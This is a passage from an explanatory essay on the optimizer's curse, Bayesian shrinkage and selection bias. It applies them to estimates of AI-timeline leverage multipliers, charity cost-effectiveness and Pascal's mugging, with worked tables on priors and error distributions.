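| 16 | 9.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 64 | 3.2 points | 3.8 points |
| 256 | 0.1 points | 1.3 points |

The predicted and actual overstatement agree well on average, but not in individual settings. On one task with 16 questions, the overstatement was 12.9 points against a prediction of 7.0. The formula seems to be a good guide to how much a selection method overstates results over many decisions, but a poor guide to any single decision.

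Hu and Tang's predictions also account for the rule that new instructions had to beat the old ones. Such a rule causes overestimation even when there is only one candidate. Suppose the true effect of a change is one error spread below zero, and people adopt the change only if its estimated effect is positive. When they adopt it, they have overestimated its effect by 1.53 error spreads on average. An analyst who writes up a leverage comparison only when the multiplier is large applies the same kind of filter, and readers never learn about the comparisons with multipliers near 1.

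### Errors that options share

The simplest assumption is that the errors in the estimates are independent, but it is often a poor one. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing one oil field that all rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, but the error doesn't favor any plan over the others.

How much the planner overestimates the chosen option depends on how the errors are correlated. With two equally good options, each estimate might be equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the planner overestimates the chosen option by half a unit on average. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average overestimate is zero. Each estimate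 is as unreliable as when the errors are independent, but choosing the higher one adds no bias. If the errors are always opposite, the planner always picks the estimate that is too high and overestimates by a full unit. For equal options whose errors are normal with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ between each pair, expected disappointment is κσ√(1 − ρ), where κ depends on the number of options. With three options, a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 0.85σ to 0.60σ.

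Estimates of timeline leverage probably contain errors of each kind. Someone who overrates what a year of safety research achieves will overrate it in every world, so that error cancels out of the multiplier. An error about how governments will behave by 2035 affects the 2035 world far more than the 2027 one. Delaney noted that whether the case favours short or long worlds can depend on the overall probability of catastrophe, so a wrong figure for it may raise one estimate and lower the other, which increases the bias from choosing the higher estimate. Nobody has measured the balance between these errors, so a planner can't assume that they cancel.

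### The Bayesian remedy

Smith and Winkler recommend combining every estimate with a prior and ranking the options by posterior mean. In the normal case, their revised estimate for an option is

αV + (1 − α)m, with α = 1/(1 + (σ/τ)²)

Multiplying the top and bottom of α by τ² gives τ²/(τ² + σ²), which is w. The adjustment is therefore the same as Karnofsky's, although he was concerned with a single rough estimate and Smith and Winkler with a choice among many.

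The same formula works for both problems because a planner chooses by looking at the estimates. An option's posterior mean is by definition its average true value given those estimates. This holds whichever option the planner picks, as long as the choice depends only on the estimates. Smith and Winkler call this "proper conditioning", and van Zwet and Cator make the same point about single estimates. With three options and both spreads equal to 1, the highest estimate averages 1.20 above the prior mean. Shrinkage halves that to 0.60, which is also how far the chosen option's true value averages above the prior mean.

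The formula doesn't include the number of options. An estimate of 2 has the same posterior mean whether it was higher than two other estimates or two hundred, provided that the other estimates carry no information about this option. Searching through more options tends to produce a higher winning estimate, but the formula already reduces higher estimates by more, so a planner who has shrunk every estimate properly shouldn't subtract 0.85σ as well.

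One commenter on lukeprog's post objected that the adjusted figures are just more estimates, so the same problem should come back. It does if the prior is wrong. Suppose the planner in the last example believes true values vary twice as much as they do. The weight becomes 0.8 instead of 0.5, the planner expects 0.96, and a disappointment of 0.36 remains. A prior can also be too sceptical. In the simulations of *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), shrinking towards a fixed prior removed the bias when the prior was correct. It did worse and worse as the true effects grew larger than the prior implied, while taking estimates at face value did better.

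Ben-Haim accepts that the remedy works in theory but asks where the distributions would come from. He prefers to set a minimum acceptable value and choose the option that would still meet it under the largest errors. This means ranking each option by (estimate − minimum)/size of error. The method needs no prior and also favours well-grounded estimates, but the ranking can change with the minimum, which the planner has to pick. For a planner who wants to do the most good on average, a rough prior seems better than an arbitrary minimum.

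### A wrong expectation and a wrong choice

Overestimating the chosen option doesn't by itself mean that another option would have been better. If all the estimates are equally rough and share a prior, every option has the same w and the same m. Shrinkage then moves all the estimates towards the same point in the same proportion, which preserves their order. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) writes in *The optimizer's curse*, a July post on his blog, that the decisions are fine and the mistake is to expect too much from them. Berman and colleagues found in simulations that picking the treatment with the highest unadjusted average kept regret lowest whenever the treatments really differed.

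Gelman studied a version of the problem with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu in 2007. A decision tree shows the situations that may arise and the options open in each. If an analyst picks the option with the highest estimated payoff in every branch and averages those estimates, the result overstates the plan's value. A planner who intends to wait and respond to whichever timeline appears will overrate the benefit of waiting in the same way, even if each planned response is the best one available.

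Overestimating the winner can still lead to a wrong choice when the planner compares it with something outside the ranking. For example, a person may change careers for an option that seems five times as good as their present job, but not for one that is 1.5 times as good. The choice between timeline worlds involves a similar comparison, because the planner has to weigh the leverage multiplier against the odds of the two worlds. Shrinkage pulls the multiplier towards 1 but doesn't change the odds, so the short world can lose its lead even if the two leverage estimates are equally rough.

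When some estimates are rougher than others, the ranking becomes unreliable. A reader of lukeprog's post gave an example with ten boxes of coins. One has an accurate label that says 50. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and they say 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Each of these nine boxes contains 45 coins, although most people would choose the one labelled 60. With nine such labels, at least one was likely to come out well above 50 by luck, so the accurate box was the better choice.

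titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, a post from February 2026 by a pseudonymous writer, measured this effect in a simulated charity evaluation. The evaluator estimates how many lives each of 30 programmes saves per million dollars. True values follow a normal curve with mean 0 and spread 100. In the first version, every estimate has an error spread of 50. Over ten thousand runs, the top programme's estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, or around 25%. The evaluator still picked the truly best programme slightly more than half the time, and no adjustment would have changed the choice.

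In the second version, 15 of the programmes are "speculative", with an error spread of 200, and the other 15 are "grounded" and keep the error spread of 50. The speculative programmes are no better or worse on average. Even so, an evaluator who took the highest estimate chose a speculative programme 93% of the time. According to titotal, about 70% of the evaluator's choices were wrong. Ignoring the speculative programmes would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

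The formulas above show why:

| | Grounded | Speculative |
|---|---|---|
| Error spread | 50 | 200 |
| Average of the highest estimate among 15 | 194 | 388 |
| Weight on the estimate (w) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average true value of that programme | 155 | 78 |

The top speculative programme looks twice as good as the top grounded one but is actually half as good. When titotal multiplied the grounded estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2, the evaluator chose a grounded programme 90% of the time and was right 75% of the time. This saved more lives on average than any other strategy, including ignoring speculative programmes, because occasionally a speculative estimate was high enough to rank first even after the reduction. A quarter of the choices were still wrong because shrinking the estimates allows for noise but can't remove it.

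These results depend on assuming that true values vary equally in both kinds of programme. As titotal points out, if speculative programmes had errors four times as large and true values that also varied four times as much, their estimates would deserve the same weight as those of grounded ones. So having a rougher estimate is not enough reason to mark a speculative option down further than a grounded one. But someone who wants to keep its high estimate has to argue that speculative options vary more in true value. The high estimate is weak evidence for this, because large errors would also produce it.

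### Auctions and regression to the mean

Economists had described a similar problem in auctions decades earlier. Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield noticed in 1971 that firms were earning less than they had intended from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Richard Thaler's *The Winner's Curse* (1988) explains why. A tract of seabed is worth roughly the same to every firm, but each firm's experts estimate that value separately. The firm with the most optimistic experts tends to bid the most and win the tract, and then either loses money or earns less than it expected.

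Bidders can overpay even if most of them are too pessimistic. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson tested this in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* by having business students bid for jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. Thaler reports that the students' average guess was $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01.

A commenter on Gelman's post described the auction problem, and Gelman replied that it has a similar mathematical structure to the optimizer's curse. In both, someone acts on the highest of several noisy estimates. But in an auction many people estimate the value of one thing, while in the optimizer's curse one person estimates the values of many things. The correction differs because a bidder can't see the rival estimates and learns from winning that they were probably lower. The more rivals there were, the more the winner has probably overestimated,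 so a sensible bidder allows for their number. A planner who ranks options already has all the estimates, so seeing which is highest adds no information.

Arguments about timelines can have either problem. An analyst who compares several worlds and recommends the one that looks best faces the optimizer's curse. But if twenty people each estimate the same multiplier and the one with the highest figure writes the widely read post, its readers are more like the winning bidder. They need to ask how many other people considered the question and found nothing worth writing about.

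*Regression to the mean* is the more general tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. The student with the top mark in one exam will probably do a little worse in the next, and the student with the lowest mark will probably improve. This happens even when nobody is choosing between options. Hu and Tang identify the disappointment in their formula as the selected candidate's regression to the mean. But the proof at the start of this section covers more cases, because it holds for any fixed set of true values and doesn't assume they come from a distribution with a mean to regress towards.

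For the same reason, the lowest estimate is usually too low. In the example with three equal options, it is too low by 0.85 error spreads on average. A timeline world that came last in a comparison is therefore probably a better choice than it looks. The estimated gap between it and the winner also tends to be too wide, because the winner's estimate is usually too high.

New evidence that played no part in the choice can correct the winner's estimate without a prior. When Hu and Tang tested the original and final instructions on 64 questions never used for selection, the average bias in the reported gain disappeared, although individual results were still off by about 6 points. A second analyst who estimates a recommended multiplier without seeing the first figure would provide a similar check. The second estimate will probably be lower, even if the first analyst did nothing wrong.

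## When an estimate has already been adjusted

A Bayesian planner who has shrunk every estimate and picked the highest does not lower it again for having been picked, though they may want to. In conventional statistics, by contrast, someone who tests ten drugs and reports the best one has to allow for having tested ten. In *Selection Paradoxes of Bayesian Inference* (1994), the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out that Bayesians have the same posterior for a drug whether they chose it in advance or because it had the best result. Dawid saw nothing illogical in this, but thought it should make Bayesians look harder at their priors.

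### Why winning adds no information

An option's posterior mean already takes account of every estimate, and anyone who has the estimates can see which is highest. Hearing that the third of three options won therefore changes nothing:

E(μ₃ | V₁, V₂, V₃, and V₃ is the highest) = E(μ₃ | V₁, V₂, V₃)

*A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) illustrates this with a simulation. Each run had ten drugs whose true effects had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 2, so the weight on each estimate should be 0.2. In 500 runs Senn recorded a drug picked at random, and in another 500 the drug with the highest estimate. The drugs picked for the highest estimate had much higher estimates, but the relation between estimate and true effect was almost the same in both groups, with a slope of 0.19 for the random drugs and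 0.20 for the others. A drug with an estimate of 4 therefore had a true effect of about 0.8 on average, whether it was picked at random or for having the highest estimate.

Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, explains that anyone who knows the prior exactly has, in effect, already seen thousands of drugs measured with enormous samples, so the results for nine more add almost nothing.

Real priors are less certain than that. If the drugs belong to one chemical family and nobody knows how good the family is, each result is evidence about the others. For example, suppose the prior mean is 0, the error variance is half the prior variance, and the best of five drugs has an estimate of 3 while the other four average 1. If the drugs are unrelated, the best one has a posterior mean of 2. If 80% of the prior variance comes from differences between families, Senn's formula gives 1.7, because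 the weaker results of the other four lower it. If only 20% does, the formula gives 2.1, because the other four's average of 1 is still above the prior mean.

Even here, having the highest estimate doesn't in itself change a drug's adjustment, because the same formula applies to all five drugs. Neighbouring timeline worlds are probably related much as drugs in one family are, so a high estimate of leverage for 2027 deserves more suspicion if the same analyst's estimates for 2026 and 2028 are low.

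### When the posterior leaves something out

Readers often see only the highest of several estimates. *Demystifying the bias from selective inference* (Lu and Deng, 2016) calculates the error a reader makes by shrinking that estimate correctly but ignoring that it was the highest. The error depends on what the options have in common. If their true values are more closely correlated than the errors in their estimates, the reader will expect too much. If the errors are more closely correlated, the reader will expect too little, because the other options' low estimates suggest that a shared error pulled every estimate down. Applying a standard penalty to the highest estimate could therefore make it less accurate.

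The case for allowing for selection is much stronger when the competing figures all measure the same thing. Senn imagines someone who takes 200 measurements of one treatment, splits them at random into ten groups of 20 and reports only the group with the highest average. A Bayesian has to allow for that selection because the other nine groups contain evidence about the same treatment.

*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2008) shows how large the difference can be. Students' abilities have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, the errors in their exam scores also have a spread of 1, and a college admits everyone who scores above 0. A professor who sees that an admitted student scored 1 should predict an ability of 0.5, which is ordinary shrinkage. Yekutieli contrasts this with a case that amounts to letting every student resit the exam until they score above 0 and recording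 only that score. A score of 1 then implies an ability of 0.10.

Shrinkage doesn't protect readers who see only the highest of twenty analysts' estimates of one leverage multiplier, because each analyst shrinks without knowing the other nineteen estimates. If the prior mean is 0, and the prior and the estimation error each have a standard deviation of 1, the highest posterior mean averages 0.93, while the true value averages 0. Pooling the twenty estimates fixes this. A single analyst can create the same problem by running one model under twenty sets of assumptions and publishing the most striking result.

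### A correct posterior needs a correct prior

Yekutieli also simulated 100,000 true values and an estimate of each, then used a standard test to select the 932 that looked most interesting. With the correct prior, 95% intervals contained the true value in 95.3% of the selected cases. With a flat prior, which treats every value as equally likely and so does not shrink the estimates, the intervals contained the true value in 95.1% of all 100,000 cases but only 65.4% of the selected ones.

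*Bayesian Selective Inference* (Rasines and Young, 2020) explains why a flat prior isn't neutral, although it looks it. Suppose an analyst reports an estimate only if it is positive. If the true value is far above zero, this rule rarely excludes an estimate, but if the true value is close to zero, the rule mostly lets through estimates that are too high. A very wide prior puts most of its probability far from zero, so using one in effect assumes that selection did little harm. In a comment relayed under Senn's post, Dawid wrote that selection can make a Bayesian's conclusions enormously more sensitive to the prior.

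Rasines and Young go further and recommend a correction for selection in general. They show that even with the right prior, the usual intervals can fail badly when the true value is one that rarely gets selected. This matters to a scientist who wants a guarantee for every possible true value, but a planner who wants to do the most good on average needs estimates that are right on average across the prior, which the uncorrected posterior provides.

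When there are many similar estimates, statisticians can avoid guessing the prior. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, uses a result that dates from the 1950s:

posterior mean = V + σ² × (slope of log f at V)

Here f is the distribution of all the estimates, which anyone with enough estimates can plot. If f is a normal curve with mean m and variance τ² + σ², its log has slope −(V − m)/(τ² + σ²), and the formula becomes the familiar wV + (1 − w)m. Companies that run many experiments can also estimate a prior from past results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* compares methods on 167 real experiments that were replicated. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by 12% relative to the raw results, and a version that varied the shrinkage between experiments reduced it by 21%.

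Nobody has a comparable collection of leverage multipliers, so a planner's prior will be partly guesswork. If the prior seems too generous, the planner should change it rather than lower an estimate because it came out highest, which would be another flat discount.

### Raw figures and considered judgements

These results are about posteriors, but analysts seldom state whether their published leverage figures are posteriors. One analyst may multiply three guesses and publish the product, which still needs shrinking. Another may start from the same product, decide that it is implausibly high and publish a lower figure that they believe. A reader who shrinks that lower figure again counts the prior twice.

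In the earlier example, the prior is centred on 1 and uncertain by a factor of 3, and the estimate is uncertain by a factor of 5, so a raw multiplier of 10 becomes 2.1. If an analyst publishes the 2.1 and a reader shrinks it in the same way, it falls to 1.3. A planner who gives the short world a 40% chance needs a multiplier above 1.5 to favour planning for it, so the second correction would reverse the decision.

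Statisticians make this mistake too. According to *Leveraging effect size distributions to improve polygenic risk scores*, a paper on predicting disease from many genetic variants, an earlier method by So and colleagues estimated each variant's effect with Tweedie's formula and then multiplied the result by the probability that the effect was real. The formula already accounts for that probability, so the method adjusted for it twice. In an invented example, a variant has a 50% chance of an effect of 2 and a 50% chance of no effect. Its posterior mean is 1, and multiplying by 50% again gives 0.5.

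The simplest way to find out whether an author has already adjusted a published estimate is to ask whether they would bet on it. Nobody will observe the true multiplier, but the author could bet on what an equally careful analyst would estimate without having seen the first figure. An author who publishes 10 but expects the other analyst to arrive at about 3 believes the true multiplier is close to 3.

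It also helps to know whether the author changed the figure after comparing it with other cases. Suppose an author calculated 30, noticed that this made a month's work in one world worth two and a half years in the other, found nothing comparable elsewhere, and settled on 8. That author has used a prior, even without writing one down. An author who made the same comparison and kept the 30 should be able to explain why this case is exceptional.

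An estimate made by multiplying guesses together is usually unadjusted, and shrinking each guess doesn't fully correct the product. Suppose a multiplier is the product of four independent factors, and the analyst shrinks each factor towards a prior centred on 1 and uncertain by a factor of 3. Together, these priors imply that the product is uncertain by a factor of 9. A planner who thinks overall multipliers vary only by a factor of 3 should still shrink the product, though by less than if the factors had not been adjusted.

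Sometimes the author has already adjusted an estimate, but with a prior that the reader finds too generous. The reader should then undo the author's adjustment before applying their own. Suppose the author adjusted a raw estimate of 10 down to a published 2.1. A reader whose prior is uncertain by only a factor of 2 should apply it to the 10, which gives 1.4. Applying it to the 2.1 gives 1.1, which is too low even under the reader's own prior.

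### Planning for your own mistakes

A considered judgement is a correct posterior only if the person making it weighed the evidence properly, and people often have reason to think they won't. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a short philosophical dialogue, considers what someone with this doubt should plan to do. It continues a story by Nick Bostrom in which Pascal gives his wallet to a stranger who claims to have magical powers and promises him 10¹⁸ days of happy life. Pascal thought there was a 10⁻¹⁶ chance that the stranger was telling the truth, so he expected 100 days in return for a wallet worth one day.

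Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers will ask him how likely they are to be honest, then promise enough to make the deal attractive. Pascal agrees to decide now how he will respond tomorrow. If he could be sure of judging each mugger's honesty correctly, he should plan to accept every offer with an expected return of more than one day. But a small error matters a great deal, since a deal that is good at a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ can be terrible at 10⁻¹⁹.

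They begin with a simple model. Half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal's guess about which kind he has met is no better than a coin toss. Whatever he guesses, the chance averages about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. A mugger then makes an offer that seems to Pascal to be worth 1.5 days:

- If Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger has to promise 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. That promise is really worth about 0.75 days, which is less than the wallet.
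- If Pascal guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to promise 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which is really worth about 7,500.

Pascal should therefore plan to refuse muggers who seem relatively honest and accept those who seem especially dishonest. He finds this bizarre, but it follows from shrinkage, because a surprisingly low estimate is probably too low. He should also plan to accept generous offers. If he guesses 10⁻¹⁶ and the offer seems to be worth 100 days, it is really worth about 50 days, and he should take it.

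Pascal objects that if he knows his guess is worthless, he should ignore it when he meets the mugger and keep his probability at 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. More generally, he should treat his own estimate as evidence and adopt whatever probability such estimates usually indicate. If he does this correctly, his plan needs no further correction. Arnauld replies that Pascal's real estimates are not worthless, so he has to judge how far to trust them, and he may misjudge that too.

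Arnauld's more realistic model measures errors in orders of magnitude. Pascal's prior for the probability is centred on 10⁻¹⁶ with a spread of two orders of magnitude, and the errors in his estimates have a spread of three. Arnauld concludes that Pascal should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225. Pascal should then refuse an offer that seems to return 100 times the wallet's value but accept one that seems to return 1,000 times.

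Those figures don't follow from the assumptions. Shrinkage puts the posterior median at about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, almost 600 times below the estimate. But the expected return depends on the mean, which is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹² because the posterior is so wide. That is above the estimate, so Pascal should accept both offers. Arnauld's general point still holds for higher estimates. Pascal should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ by about 9, so he should reject an offer that seems to return five times the wallet's value but accept one that seems to return 100 times its value.

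Since the discount is always finite, a large enough promise can outweigh it. Arnauld admits that planning for mistakes therefore doesn't settle whether anyone should make sacrifices for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. He thinks it helps more with the practical problem of donors comparing mosquito nets with speculative projects, where nobody is tailoring the promise to the donor's estimate.

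Someone choosing between timeline worlds can plan in the same way. Suppose you give the short world a 20% chance, so you need a multiplier above 4. You know that after a month among colleagues with short timelines, your considered multipliers tend to be twice what you later think reasonable. You could decide in advance to switch plans only if your figure exceeds 8. The higher threshold corrects an error that your judgement still contains, so it doesn't count your scepticism twice. If you have already halved the figure for that reason, the threshold should go back to 4. If your considered judgements usually turn out too low, you have equally good reason to set it below 4.

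## How the shape of the distributions changes the answer

In Russell's dialogue, the discount on a mugger's promise is always finite, so a large enough promise outweighs it. Karnofsky had concluded instead, in 2011, that once a claim is wild enough, making it wilder should lower the value you give it. Both arguments use Bayes's rule, but they make different assumptions about how common extreme values are and how errors grow with the size of a claim.

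### Why larger claims count for less in Karnofsky's model

In Pascal's mugging, a stranger can always threaten so many people that handing over a few dollars seems to have a higher expected value than refusing, however unlikely the threat is to be real.

In his original post for GiveWell, Karnofsky gave the value of a person's actions a normal prior with mean 0 and spread 1. Someone then claims that an action is worth X, but the claim is so rough that the right figure could easily be 0 or 2X, so its error spread is also X. Putting τ = 1 and σ = X into the shrinkage formula gives

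w = 1/(1 + X²), so posterior mean = X/(X² + 1)

The value given by Karnofsky's formula peaks at 0.5 when the claim, X, is 1 and then falls. A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. Discounting every claim by 99.99% gives almost the same result as the formula for a claim of 100, about 0.01. But for a claim of a million, the flat discount gives 100 and the formula gives about a millionth.

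This result depends on the error spread growing with the claim, as well as on the normal prior. If the spread stayed the same for every claim, the posterior mean would rise in proportion to X. A reader of GiveWell's cross-post on LessWrong suspected that the growing error caused much of the result, and asked why suspicion of high estimates should be counted again when it is already in the prior. Karnofsky's reason was that a back-of-the-envelope estimate always leaves about the same chance, here 16%, that the action is no better than average. He saw no obvious reason to change that chance when such an estimate rises from 5 to 500, and keeping it constant requires the error spread to grow in proportion to the claim.

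Ord doubted that errors grow so fast. Under GiveWell's follow-up post, he suggested X/2 or the square root of X instead. The two suggestions have quite different consequences:

| Error spread | Posterior mean | As the claim grows |
|---|---|---|
| X | X/(1 + X²) | peaks at 0.5, then falls towards 0 |
| X/2 | X/(1 + X²/4) | peaks at 1, then falls towards 0 |
| √X | X/(1 + X) | keeps rising but never reaches 1 |
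| 1 | X/2 | rises without limit |

Karnofsky argued that anyone whose final estimate always rises with the size of the claim seems open to Pascal's mugging. A planner with the errors in the third row is a counterexample, because their estimate always rises with the claim, but no claim can make paying the mugger look better than an action one standard deviation above average.

Another reader, Ron Noble, found it strange that a higher estimate could lower the final figure. He pointed out that the model also makes a charity that looks wonderful more likely to be terrible, because the errors spread in both directions. Karnofsky replied that the second effect disappears on a logarithmic scale, and that he found the first one natural. If he had calculated that mosquito nets save a life for $0.0001, he would have assumed he had made a mistake.

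### Successes that a normal prior rules out

Carl Shulman, who commented on both versions of the follow-up, objected to the prior itself. A distribution has *thin tails* if extreme values become rare quickly, and the normal curve's tails are very thin. About one value in 30,000 lies more than four standard deviations above the mean, and about one in 800 billion lies more than seven above. A charity at the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above average, so under a normal prior, a charity ten times as far above average should turn up about once in 10³⁷.

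Vaccination programmes, smallpox eradication and the Green Revolution (which spread high-yielding crops) all seem to beat typical charity in rich countries by more than that. Someone who held a normal prior could never believe these successes were real, even in hindsight, because a hoax or a systematic error would always be a more likely explanation.

Shulman then used the prior to build what he called a "Charity Doomsday Argument". Astronomers have tracked 90% of the asteroids large enough to cause a dinosaur-scale extinction, for a few million dollars a year over a couple of decades. If humanity has a good chance of a long and populous future, some work of this kind must do immense good per dollar. But a normal prior makes such effectiveness practically impossible, so anyone who holds it must conclude that humanity has no such future. Shulman thought it absurd to draw that conclusion from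 intuitions about charity.

He considered a lognormal prior less bad but still too thin-tailed. A lognormal prior can accommodate large successes, but only if it is wide. David Barry, a commenter on GiveWell's original post, guessed that GiveWell would expect the middle 95% of charities in one field to cover four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, and that Giving What We Can would expect only one. With the wider prior, about one charity in 2,000 is at least 100 times as good as a charity at the 90th percentile. With the narrower prior, the figure is about one in 10²⁰.

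Ord objected that neither curve suits the cases Karnofsky wanted to use it for. He wrote that the correct distribution for Pascal's mugging isn't lognormal, and that even the cost-effectiveness of health programmes in poor countries demonstrably isn't. Some programmes do harm, which a lognormal curve can't represent. Others save nearly as much money as they cost, so the good they do per dollar spent has no upper limit. His own informal prior mixed normal, lognormal and more skewed curves.

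Some claims are also nearly all-or-nothing, so the prior for them has two peaks. A commenter on GiveWell's cross-post imagined a charity that says it has a safe, effective HIV vaccine for $20 a dose. Either the charity is lying or mistaken, or it is absurdly effective, and the truth is unlikely to lie halfway between.

Karnofsky answered that his prior and errors describe the expected value of actions, not their outcomes. A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, but an estimate of how much a donation changes its probability can be wrong by any amount. He thought a lognormal curve was a reasonable approximation, and that his main conclusions didn't depend on it.

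The first part of this answer works for poorly understood risks, where the probability is itself a wild guess, but less well for the vaccine. If a claim of X is true with probability p and worthless otherwise, its expected value is pX, and a flat discount is correct as long as p doesn't depend on X. A larger claim is worth less only if p falls proportionally faster than X rises. *Pascal's mugging*, an encyclopedia entry, describes a prior in which the chance that someone can affect 10ⁿ people is about 1 in 10ⁿ, so a mugger gains nothing by claiming to affect more people.

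### Three priors compared

That balanced prior is a *power law*. Under a power law, the chance that the true value exceeds x is (c/x)^a, where c is the lowest possible value (the cutoff) and a is the *tail index*. A lower index means a heavier tail. With an index of 1, values above 10x are a tenth as common as values above x, however large x is.

Suppose that the estimate's errors are normal on the logarithmic scale with spread σ. Write ℓ for the logarithm of the true value. On this scale, the power law becomes an exponential curve, proportional to exp(−aℓ), and Bayes's rule gives a posterior proportional to

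exp( −aℓ − (ln X − ℓ)²/(2σ²) )

Completing the square turns this into a normal curve centred on ln X − aσ², still with spread σ. In ordinary units, far above the cutoff,

posterior median = X × exp(−aσ²)

With a power-law prior, the correction divides every large claim by the same number. This follows from Tweedie's formula, in which the correction is proportional to the slope of the logarithm of the distribution of estimates. On a logarithmic scale, a power law keeps that slope constant for large claims, whereas a lognormal prior makes it steeper the further a claim is from the centre, so bigger claims shrink by a bigger factor.

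The table compares the three priors. Karnofsky's normal prior has mean 0 and spread 1, and the error spread equals the claim. The lognormal prior is centred on 1 and uncertain by a factor of 3. The power law has a cutoff of 1 and an index of 1. In the last two columns, estimates are uncertain by a factor of 5, so under the lognormal prior an estimate of X has a posterior median of X^w, with w = 0.32.

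| Claim (X) | Normal prior, posterior mean | Lognormal prior, posterior median | Power-law prior, posterior median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 9.0 | 75 |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | 81 | 75,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.000000001 | about 725 | 75 million |

The units differ: standard deviations in the first column of results, multiples of the prior's median in the second and multiples of its cutoff in the third. The trends are nevertheless clear. As the claim grows, its corrected value falls towards nothing under the normal prior, rises slowly under the lognormal and keeps pace with the claim under the power law. (For a claim of 10, the cutoff still matters, so the power-law figure comes from the full posterior rather than the short formula.)

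The discount can be large even with a heavy-tailed prior. With an index of 1 and errors of a factor of 5, the power law divides large claims by 13. With an index of 2, it divides them by about 180, and with an index of 1 but errors of a factor of 10, by about 200. *On priors*, an essay on evaluating charities, calculates posteriors under both lognormal and power-law priors to check whether its conclusions hold under both. Its estimate for campaigns to free hens from cages had a spread of 0.56 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.6. A power law would divide a large estimate with that spread by about 5 for an index of 1 and by about 28 for an index of 2.

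These figures are posterior medians. The posterior mean is higher by a factor of exp(σ²/2). In the example with an index of 1 and errors of a factor of 5, the mean is 27% of the claim, compared with 7.5% for the median.

Karnofsky thought his conclusions depended mainly on whether the prior chance of having an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises, which for a power law means an index a above 1. He said he hadn't proved this, but it is correct under his assumption that the spread of the error equals the size of the claim. A huge claim X then fits almost equally well with every modest true value, so it provides hardly any evidence for choosing between them. It favours a true value near X over one near 0 by a factor of only about 1.65. Values near X have a prior probability of roughly X^(−a), so they contribute roughly X^(1−a) to the posterior mean. As X increases, that contribution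 shrinks towards zero if a is above 1 and rises if a is below 1.

But the test is unreliable if estimates are uncertain by the same factor whatever their size. An index of 2 passes the test easily, yet the posterior estimate still rises in proportion to the claim. Whether larger claims lead to larger posterior estimates therefore depends on the errors as well as the prior.

The same is true of leverage multipliers. If an analyst's method leaves the same 16% chance of no advantage for every estimate, the error spread equals the logarithm of the estimated multiplier. With the lognormal prior from the table, the posterior median then cannot exceed √3, or about 1.7, whatever the estimate. An estimate of 10 gives a posterior median of 1.5, and an estimate of 1,000 gives only 1.2.

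When the error factor stays at 5, the shape of the prior matters surprisingly little for multipliers of ordinary size. A multiplier can be below 1, so the fair comparison is with a power law that falls off equally in both directions from 1. With an index of 1, the results are:

| Estimated multiplier | Lognormal prior | Two-sided power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 8.6 |

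The correction to a multiplier of 10 depends mainly on how wide the prior is and how rough the estimate is, so the shape of the tails can be ignored. For a multiplier of 100, the shape changes the answer by a factor of two. For claims about the whole future of humanity, it can determine the answer entirely.

### Heavy tails in the errors

In the power-law column, a claim of a billion has an adjusted value of 75 million, which is a strange result for Pascal's mugging. The calculation treats the claim as a measurement that is rarely wrong by more than a factor of 25. A careful analyst might produce such a measurement, but anybody can say "a billion" just as easily when the true value is 1.

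To allow for this, suppose that 1% of estimates bear no relation to the true value and are equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and a billion on a logarithmic scale. The other 99% have errors of a factor of 5, and the prior is the same power law with an index of 1.

| Claim | Chance that it is a real measurement | Posterior median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88% | 58 |
| 10,000 | 43% | 8 |
| 1 million | 0.7% | 2 |

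A small share of nonsense estimates is enough to restore Karnofsky's conclusion. True values of a million are so rare that a report of one is probably a gross error, so the planner returns to the prior, whose median is 2. The results in the table depend on the tails of both distributions, because an extreme estimate is mostly error when very large errors are more common than very large true values, but deserves some belief when they are less common.

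This also limits what a planner can gain by searching through more options. Suppose true values are normal with mean 0 and spread 1. Most estimates have an error spread of 1, but one in a hundred has an error spread of 10, and the planner can't tell which. If the planner picks the option with the highest estimate out of 10, its true value averages about 1.0. With 10,000 options, that average falls to about 0.25, because the highest estimate nearly always has the larger error spread. A planner who knew how the errors were distributed would pass over the highest estimates and pick an option with an estimate of about 4.3, whose true value would average 1.9.

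With errors of this kind, selection not only raises expectations too high but also leads the planner to a worse option than a less ambitious search would have found. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* pointed to a similar result in a 2012 paper by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. The result holds only if the reliability of the estimates varies enough between options. The commenter worried that it does in comparisons across causes, since estimates of the value of AI safety research are far less certain than estimates of the short-term benefits of giving cash to poor people.

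### Ranking extinction risks

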